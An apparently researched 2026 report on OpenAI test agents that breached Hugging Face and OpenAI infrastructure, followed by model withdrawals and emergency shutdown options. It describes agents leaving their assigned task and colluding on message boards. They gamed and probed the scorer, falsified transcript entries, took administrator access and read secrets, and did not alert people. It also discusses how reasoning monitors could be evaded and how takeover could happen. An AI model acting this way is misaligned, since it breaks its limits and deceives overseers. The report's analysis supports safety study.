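OpenAI treated the crash as a break-in to one service. It blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights, withdrew their shared credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. It resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

The rebuilt service was still useful to the agents because many of them shared it and it could fetch material from the internet. Containing them therefore depended on their not finding another flaw in it, and they found several that nobody had known about.

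The repair also left the model unchanged. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that elaborate cheating and data sharing between agents that should have been working alone both rose during a training run that contributed to the model. Training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. Erasing the messages did not remove any tendency that training had put into the weights.

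The message board's quick return supports this explanation. Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to an agent that had decided its task was impossible and asked for help. That agent didn't know that others had set up a different message board about five hours earlier. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Because agents had come up with the practice independently twice in one day, deleting a message board was unlikely to end it.

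OpenAI also kept the tests that had caused the trouble. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to take part.

Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports assumed that they wanted to steal answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of meeting one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. However, they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while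 about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have handed in their flags and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

That is a problem for Drexler's advice to give AI systems bounded tasks. An agent that is never sure its answer will count can always do more to improve its chances, even if its task looks bounded, as retrieving one flag does. OpenAI had also limited how much computing each agent could use, but these agents had what they needed on the first day and were still working on the scorer three days later.

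### How OpenAI stopped the agents

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

By the next day OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the research model and others in the same family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. The company also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release.

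On 29 July, six days after OpenAI reported that it had shut down all the models, staff found another version from the same family still in light use. OpenAI had missed it despite owning the servers and having strong reason to be thorough. A recall that depended on thousands of people outside the company would presumably miss more.

No source reports that any agent resisted the stop, but this is limited evidence of compliance. Nothing suggests that the agents knew the stop was coming, and the outside investigation covered events only up to 13 July.

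Two earlier interruptions fell within that period. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect something outside the agents ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents carried on, and on 13 July agents regained administrator rights on OpenAI's package service.

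The second interruption came when Hugging Face cut off access. One agent guessed that the server was overloaded and decided to wait. Another told the others that a credential no longer worked. Their behavior looked more like a response to an ordinary outage than self-defense.

The effects of the agents' activity were harder to stop than the agents themselves. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. They could do this even if the agents that had left the material were no longer running. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems as well as stop the runs.

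### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the agents' experiments required one agent to risk failing its own task. Some agents tried to recruit others that had little of their computing budget left. The recruiters told one agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent had a very large budget left and at first doubted that it should give it up. After the others urged it on, it reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to zero. Several agents crashed or ended their runs in such experiments.

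If the agents had a drive for self-preservation, we would expect the opposite. The inequality *pV* > *c* predicts their behavior better, at least for agents that believed the scorer would disqualify them for having seen the flag in a forbidden way. For them *V*, the value of finishing, was near zero, so they had little to lose by stopping.

But an agent that cared only about its own task would also have had no reason to help the others. Many wrote that they were helping for their "peers" or the "collective". OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents work together on a shared task. Cooperation makes stopping agents one at a time less effective. For example, the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then directed hundreds of others.

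A small minority of agents refused to take part, including one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical." Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack, though many noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. One reason the agents gave was that they saw no way to do it. A company could provide a way to alert someone, but it would be unwise to count on agents to use it.

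### The safeguards that were missing

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI also found that a second AI model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

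This is good evidence that the setup around a model matters a great deal, as it did in the laboratory shutdown tests. But a hundredfold reduction, if it applied evenly, would still leave seven of the 700 attackers. The attack might instead never have started, because most agents joined after seeing others do so and would have had fewer to follow. However, the main message board began with a single agent. The finding also doesn't help with tests meant to measure a model without its safeguards, which will need stronger containment.

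OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It estimates that the system it was running by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the system with this kind of behaviour in mind. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody acted on the alarm on 27 June. OpenAI has since adopted a procedure for stopping runs after an alert.

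Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* cites a Reuters report of earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. The claim came from an unnamed person, and Reuters couldn't establish a link to the July attack.

### Halfway to a takeover, or a badly built sandbox

Cotra drew the most alarming conclusion of the three investigators. Platformer quotes an essay in which she judged the incident to be "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She argued that if agents' ambition, cooperation and deceptiveness increased by the same amount again, they might try very hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. She expected the most advanced agents to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She thought such a deployment could plausibly grow into a takeover, but her six-month forecast does not cover that step.

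The 50% is an impression, not a measurement, but some of the steps in her argument did happen in the incident. Hundreds of agents pursued a shared project that no person had given them, and they gained administrator rights on the systems meant to contain them. Other steps are missing. No source describes agents copying their weights or starting new instances of themselves. They often reasoned about getting past automatic checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. Once OpenAI made a serious effort, it shut down nearly everything in four days. That fits METR's earlier judgement that a rogue deployment couldn't survive such an effort, though these agents had two months before anyone made one.

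Several security specialists saw a more ordinary failure of isolation and monitoring. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, said OpenAI should probably have "air gapped" the tests, or run them on machines with no connection to the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the system was "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored." A commenter on the online forum post *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace* suggested running the agents' tools on isolated machines, with a single narrow channel carrying text to and from the model. The commenter thought any difficulties could be overcome at small to moderate cost.

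A related view, which is fair as a description of motive, is that the agents simply did their job. Alan Woodward, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the system "was asked to do something, and it did it." Mogull (2026), in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, likewise argues that the AI was pursuing its assigned objective and had not turned on people. But that title goes too far, because the instructions said that only the intended weakness counted, and many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay."

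The engineers are probably right that an air gap would have prevented this attack. OpenAI's technical report describes changes in that direction, including separate layers of network isolation for risky work. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

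The two sides are partly answering different questions. A better sandbox can contain a model during a test, but the freight company can't cut its agent off from outside networks, because the agent has to book trucks. Once an agent has access to other companies' systems, much more depends on whether it tends to leave alone the things it could reach but shouldn't touch, which is what Cotra is worried about.

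### What outsiders could not examine

Nearly everything known about events inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI or from investigators it invited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

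Those dates did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how OpenAI ended it. The investigators also couldn't run the research model themselves, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. This was sensible containment, but it meant nobody outside the company could test how the model would have acted with advance notice of a shutdown.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to read most of them. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently in small tests aimed at the scorer. The investigators found no sign of larger falsifications, though they couldn't rule them out.

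Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents, and that its report contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. Without the prompt, the public must rely on the investigators' summary in the dispute over whether the agents did what they were told.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from tests, invented results and actions that users didn't want. Investigators with legal powers may get further than invited researchers. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states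 asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

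## What happened when deployed models were withdrawn

The research model that OpenAI shut down in July 2026 had no customers, so nobody outside the company lost anything. Since 2023, companies and governments have also withdrawn models that many people were using, all of them hosted. The difficulties came from people, and there is no sign that any of the models did anything to stay on.

| Withdrawal | Who decided | Time to take effect | Who kept access | Outcome |
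|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Data protection regulator | About a day | Everyone outside Italy | Returned after four weeks |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | About a day | Nobody | Permanent |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | No notice | Software developers | Returned to paying users within days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks' notice | Software developers | Permanent |
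| Claude in the US Defense Department, 2026 | President and defense secretary | Six months allowed | Some users, reportedly | Still in court in July |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Under five hours | No customers | Returned after 19 days |

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI must stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much of this data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the order disproportionate. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check and a form for people who didn't want it to train on their data.

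The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block to measure how much programmers relied on ChatGPT, then four months old. Their 2023 paper compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. But Italians also began using tools to bypass internet blocks more often, so some of the recovery may have come from programmers using ChatGPT again.

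In 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky published a version covering more than 36,000 programmers, with quite different results. Less experienced programmers briefly did more and better work during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. These mixed results make it hard to say whether Italian programmers as a whole depended on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI's first withdrawal of GPT-4o went smoothly because the company had an older version to put in its place. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said that users in small trials had liked the new version, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. On the night of Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions,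 and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without notice, although software developers could still use them through its programming interface. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had come to think of it as a friend. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying users would get GPT-4o back, and within a week they had. Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models people relied on for work had been a mistake.

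Users wanted a particular manner of conversation, which neither GPT-5 nor a competitor's model could supply. They weren't objecting to a loss of capability, since GPT-5 was the more capable model on most tests.

OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, this time giving two weeks' notice and saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February and didn't bring it back. The 0.1% probably understates how many people cared, because it includes free users, who had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August. If one user in twenty was paying, about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. That is still a small minority, and giving the others six months to stop using it seems to have made the retirement much easier.

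### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that used it to defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

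The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A provider can shut off a hosted model for everyone more easily than for one group of people.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recorded when access to Fable 5 ended. A script sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57 p.m., and at 9:59 p.m. the script received an error message that recommended another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The error came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

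Other companies that offered the model also had to act. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, on the same day. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions," according to the British radio station LBC.

The withdrawal was fast and, for customers, complete. But the order concerned a suspected weakness in a model's safeguards, and nobody suggested that Fable 5 was doing harm of its own accord. In a real emergency, four and a half hours might be too long. In July, OpenAI's test agents gained administrator control of a research cluster in five and a half hours or less.

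Counting time from the letter also leaves out the argument that came before it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and used export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

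Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It argues that such a finding should not be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people." Anthropic later tested whether other models could produce the technique's most serious result, code that showed how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model it tried could, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

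If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed almost none of the danger described in Amazon's report, because anyone could get the same help elsewhere. Sacks, by contrast, described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon." Anthropic didn't think the model should be withdrawn, and withdrew it only because of a legal order.

It was unclear whether the law allowed the order. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on rules that treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Those rules apply most clearly to model weights, which customers of a hosted model never receive. Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein also points out that barring foreign employees could exclude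 some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Why the models came back

Neither side wanted a long suspension. Anthropic was losing business, and Rozenshtein notes that the government had to worry about confidence in the whole American AI industry. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reports complaints from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation.

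Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and reported that it stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old one. On 26 June the government let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Secretary's letter also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day.

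Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, more information about misuse and computing power for joint research. According to Bove (2026), the Commerce Secretary explained that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. So it is hard to tell how much of the reversal was due to the repair and how much to the wider agreement or the pressure to end the suspension.

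The Anthropic order may also have affected other companies. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It launched the model more widely after the administration agreed in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the Anthropic order, a voluntary request carried an implicit threat. If so, a government may seldom need to force a withdrawal after it has done so once.

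### What Fable 5's users lost

The Next Web reported that developers went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models. It called the downgrade significant for coding-heavy work, based on a comparison of test scores. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) instead measured programmers' output by counting *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program's code) from people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

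The study compared developers who lost Fable 5 with developers who had used Opus 4.8 all along:

effect of losing Fable 5 = (change in Fable users' output) − (change in Opus users' output)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups. For example, Opus 4.8 may have slowed down when Fable's users moved to it, but it would have slowed down for both groups. Another cause could distort the comparison only if it affected Fable users alone, began on 12 June and ended on 1 July. The study also left out the first weekend and the day Fable 5 returned, because code submitted just after a switch might have been written before it.

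Fable 5 scored higher on coding tests than Opus 4.8, but developers didn't get more work done with it. This is good evidence that its users could do without it, at least for the work that pull requests measure. But a count of pull requests doesn't capture how hard the work was, and GitHub had advertised the model for long tasks it could do alone.

A bigger reservation is that the suspension was an easy test of whether people could do without Fable 5. They had used it for only three days, which was too short a time to reorganise their work around it or forget how to manage without it.

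The withdrawal may have hurt Anthropic more than its users. After the model returned, the company included it in subscriptions for a limited time, then kept extending the offer. Reece (2026) quotes Willison's view that OpenAI was winning users "simply due to the uncertainty that surrounds Fable access." Some of that uncertainty came from Anthropic's pricing rather than the government's order.

### Removing Claude from the Defense Department

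The US Defense Department had used Claude for much longer and had far more trouble giving it up. In this case the department wanted to stop and the provider wanted to continue.

Anthropic's contract barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models in February 2026, after the company refused to loosen those terms. Most agencies had to stop at once, but Trump gave the Defense Department six months. In early March the department formally labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American company.

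Until then Claude had been the only leading AI model on the department's classified networks, where officials mostly used it through software from Palantir, a data analysis company. A senior official told a reporter in February that disentangling it would be an enormous pain. In March an internal memo gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and allowed exemptions for critical operations that had no workable alternative.

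OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for classified systems within about a day of Trump's order. The department could find another supplier almost immediately, but still expected replacing the model to take months. Staff would have to connect the new model to existing software, get security approval, test it on the same tasks and learn how its mistakes differed from Claude's. Competition between providers makes a replacement faster to find, but does little to speed up these later steps.

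The courts disagreed about whether the department could enforce its decision. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and the label. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label, which the department had issued under a different law.

In June the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic "out of our building—forever." But Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, use Mythos against foreign adversaries. If so, the department kept using Anthropic's technology where it was most useful, even while its leaders were fighting the company in court.

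### How dependence builds up

These cases suggest that a model gets harder to withdraw the longer people have used it. Fable 5's users had used it for three days and apparently lost little. GPT-4o had been available for 15 months when OpenAI removed it, and the company gave in within a day. The Defense Department had used Claude on classified work for more than a year and gave itself six months to stop using it. There are too few cases to be sure, and they differ in many other ways.

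The cost to a customer of losing a model for *T* days is roughly

*k* + *T*(*v* − *w*)

where *k* is the one-off cost of switching, *v* is the value of a day's work with the model and *w* is the value of a day's work with the best alternative left.

Suppose the freight company from earlier sections gets $10,000 of work a day from its agent and loses access to it for 19 days. Switching to a replacement, whether another model or manual work, would cost $2,000. If a competitor's model could do $9,500 of work a day, the total cost would be $11,500. If the company had no AI at all and its dispatchers could do $7,000 of work a day by hand, it would be $59,000. If the dispatchers had forgotten how to book trucks and could manage only $2,000 a day, it would be $154,000.

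Skills can fade quickly when people rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the technology and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. But if the doctors did become less skilled at working alone, switching the AI off would leave patients worse off than if the centres had never adopted it.

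The formula describes a customer, but customers usually don't decide whether a model is switched off. A provider has a reason to wait for better evidence of danger, because it loses revenue for as long as the model is off and some customers never come back. Attachment is harder to put a monetary value on. For someone who saw GPT-4o as a friend, *w* was low because no other model was the same friend, even if it was better at everything else.

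### Losing control without any resistance

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that dependence of this sort could end human control over society even if no AI system ever resisted anybody. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States, markets and other institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight.
2. As AI systems become able to do this work better or more cheaply, institutions will need people less.
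3. Competition will punish any company or country that holds back.
4. Institutions that don't need people will have less reason to respond to votes, strikes or boycotts.
5. The effects will reinforce one another, because companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence politics and culture.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil has less need of its citizens' taxes and often pays less attention to what they want. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might likewise pay less attention to citizens who wanted AI systems switched off. The off switch would still work, and humans would still have authority over it, but they would have no interest in pressing it.

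One reply is that no single model is indispensable while several companies sell good ones. The Fable 5 case supports this, since most of the model's users had a close substitute within minutes. Competition also weakens a provider's bargaining power, because the provider can't threaten to leave its customers without a model.

But in every case in the table, people could replace one AI system with another or would soon get the first one back. In the freight example, a competitor's model reduces the cost from $59,000 to $11,500, but it doesn't reduce the cost of losing all AI at once. That might happen if a danger, such as a similar flaw, affected every leading model. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that competition is one of the things that push people into dependence. A company that can easily change suppliers may still be unable to go back to doing the work by hand.

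So the reply rebuts the claim that people can't withdraw a particular model, but largely leaves open whether they might become unable to withdraw AI in general. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is also much less certain than its individual steps suggest, because it requires AI to replace most human work and voters to let this continue while they can still stop it. The Defense Department's experience somewhat supports the idea that dependence delays a withdrawal, but it also shows that leaders will sometimes order one despite that dependence.

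### How customers prepare

McEachran (2026) argues in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that organisations need a plan for a shutdown. After the Fable 5 order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every piece of software that might call on a leading model, directly or indirectly. It also told them to be ready to reroute those connections and to record when access stopped and which model replaced it.

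Finding the indirect connections may be the hardest part. The freight company would know that it pays for an AI agent, but it might not know that its accounting software sends invoices to the same model. It could switch its own agent to a competitor and still be unable to send bills after the model was withdrawn.

Some companies spread their work over several providers. Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet with an obvious stake in the subject, reported in *美国对人工智能的限制促使欧洲企业分散风险* (2026) that executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision had described this practice at a Paris technology fair. Siemens was using models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba and the American company Nvidia, along with other American and European models.

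DeepSeek, Alibaba and Nvidia all publish weights that customers can run on their own servers. This protects customers if a provider or government withdraws a hosted model, but it also means that nobody can recall the published model. Each forced withdrawal may make later ones less effective, because it gives customers another reason to switch to models that nobody can take away. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) cites an industry source who said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI.

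Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, according to Chatham House, and the EU lost it days later. Austria wanted the EU to consider hosting the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). In October, Reiners (2026) wrote in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the brief shutoff was still strengthening Europe's desire for its own AI.

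Rozenshtein's analysis implies that sending the weights of Anthropic's models to servers in Europe would be the clearest case of an export, so the American government could probably forbid it. If the government allowed the move, a later worldwide withdrawal might need the agreement of two governments instead of one.

### Withdrawn models still exist

Withdrawing a model doesn't delete it. Anthropic kept Fable 5's weights throughout the suspension, which is why it could restore the model the day after the government lifted the controls. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4o's weights, so it could bring that model back within days.

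If a company keeps a withdrawn model's weights, it can restore the model if the withdrawal proves to be a mistake, so companies and regulators don't have to wait for certainty before acting. But keeping the weights also gives people who want the model back something to campaign for. After GPT-4o's retirement in 2026, some of its users asked OpenAI to publish the weights, which would have made another withdrawal impossible. If a model is dangerous, there is also a risk that someone could steal the stored weights.

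In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expressed about future models, but did not commit to acting on them. Storing weights costs very little compared with serving a model, and Anthropic said it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number.

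Anthropic made the promise partly because Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. An agent that expected people to run it again might value being shut down more highly, which in the formal models gives it less reason to resist. This would help only if the agent cared about its own future. Preserving its weights would not make an agent less resistant if it just wanted to finish today's maths problems, and Palisade's experiments found behaviour closer to this.

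Anthropic gave users' attachment to particular models as another reason. It formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but let paying customers keep using it.

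## Emergency shutdown plans and the laws proposed for them

In an emergency, people might have to stop an AI system that is attacking something or spreading, which none of the withdrawals in the previous section required. They might have to act within minutes and without knowing where every instance is running. Their options range from ending a single run to detonating nuclear weapons in space. Generally, the less they know about where the system is, the more they have to switch off along with it.

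Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, called a local cutoff technically trivial and a global one almost impossible. He also told Hall that local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far.

### Local measures

The smallest measure is to end a run, which loses only the unfinished work. Whoever does it needs an accurate list of what is running and permission to stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI had the permission it needed, but its list was incomplete, and the company overlooked one version of its research model for six days.

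Revoking an agent's credentials leaves the instance running but cuts it off from other systems. If the freight company's agent used a dispatcher's password, the company would have to lock out the dispatcher too. Revocation fails if the agent has credentials that nobody knows about, such as the administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created for themselves.

If nobody knows which instance or account is responsible, people can disconnect the whole data centre from the network or cut its power. Disconnecting it preserves what is in the machines' memory, which may help investigators, but the instances keep running. Cutting the power stops them and erases that memory. Data centres have backup batteries and generators, so somebody has to switch those off as well. Both measures interrupt service for every other customer in the building, and neither affects copies elsewhere.

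### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

All these measures are quick once somebody decides to use them. On 19 July OpenAI's staff stopped the first runs five and a half hours after an alert. The company's monitoring systems read the models' written reasoning and page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous or against its developers' wishes. Under a deadline set in August, OpenAI expects the responders to pause the activity for the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

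According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring tools should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. The whole process could therefore take up to an hour.

Under this rule, a severe alert at 12:03 on 19 July would have required a pause by 12:33, about five hours before staff began stopping the runs. The rule matters most when nobody is sure what is happening, because the run must now stop in that case instead of continuing. It might not have helped on 27 June, when the alert was genuine and staff traced its cause but decided it wasn't serious.

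The rule also depends on the monitoring. Fortune notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives, as researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. That would save up to half an hour but remove the person who might recognise a false alarm. A false alarm in a test run wastes some computing time, but one in a product with hundreds of millions of users would be much more disruptive. A rule that suits OpenAI's research may therefore not suit its deployed models.

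### Chips that need a regular signal

Mark Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher who called a single switch for AI an aspiration, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a regular signal from the authorities. "Every minute, some message must come in," he said, and a chip that didn't receive it would stop working.

A chip that needed a signal to keep running would stop when isolated, so people could stop a rogue AI system without finding it first, as long as it ran on such chips. The WannaCry ransomware, by contrast, stopped only when it received a signal, so isolated copies kept spreading.

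Manufacturers would have to build the check into the chips years before an emergency, and older chips without it would keep working. Someone would also have to guard the key used to authenticate the signal. A thief with the key could keep a rogue system running, and anyone able to block the signal could shut down computers that hospitals and banks rely on.

Designers would also have to decide how long a chip should keep running after it misses a message. A signalling service that works 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year. If chips stopped after one missed message, every failure would interrupt all the work on them. Waiting an hour would make most failures harmless, but it would also delay an emergency stop by an hour.

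### Measures with global reach

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a much worse emergency, in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

The first is an electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear warheads in space, and the pulses would induce high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At a peak field strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre conductor would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components. But metal siding on a windowless building reduces the field to about a tenth, and large computing centres may be particularly well shielded.

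The pulse also weakens with distance. One detonation would produce more than three-quarters of the peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 detonations

Even if there were enough warheads, the pulses could cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met.

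The second measure is to shut down the internet, which could stop copies of the AI from spreading or coordinating. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt this:

- **Routing.** Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The American government would need control of almost all these providers, and most are probably based abroad.
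- **Domain names.** Thirteen root servers support the system that turns names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This makes them an easier target, but other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably work for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
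- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain.

Any of these would disrupt payments, public safety and industrial control systems. They would also leave copies of the AI in place, which people would have to remove without using the internet to coordinate. Sites that disconnected during the Morris worm had the same problem on a smaller scale.

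The third measure is to use other AI systems against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. Vermeer calls both tool AI, but they would have to choose and carry out many actions without human help, which would make them agents in the usual sense.

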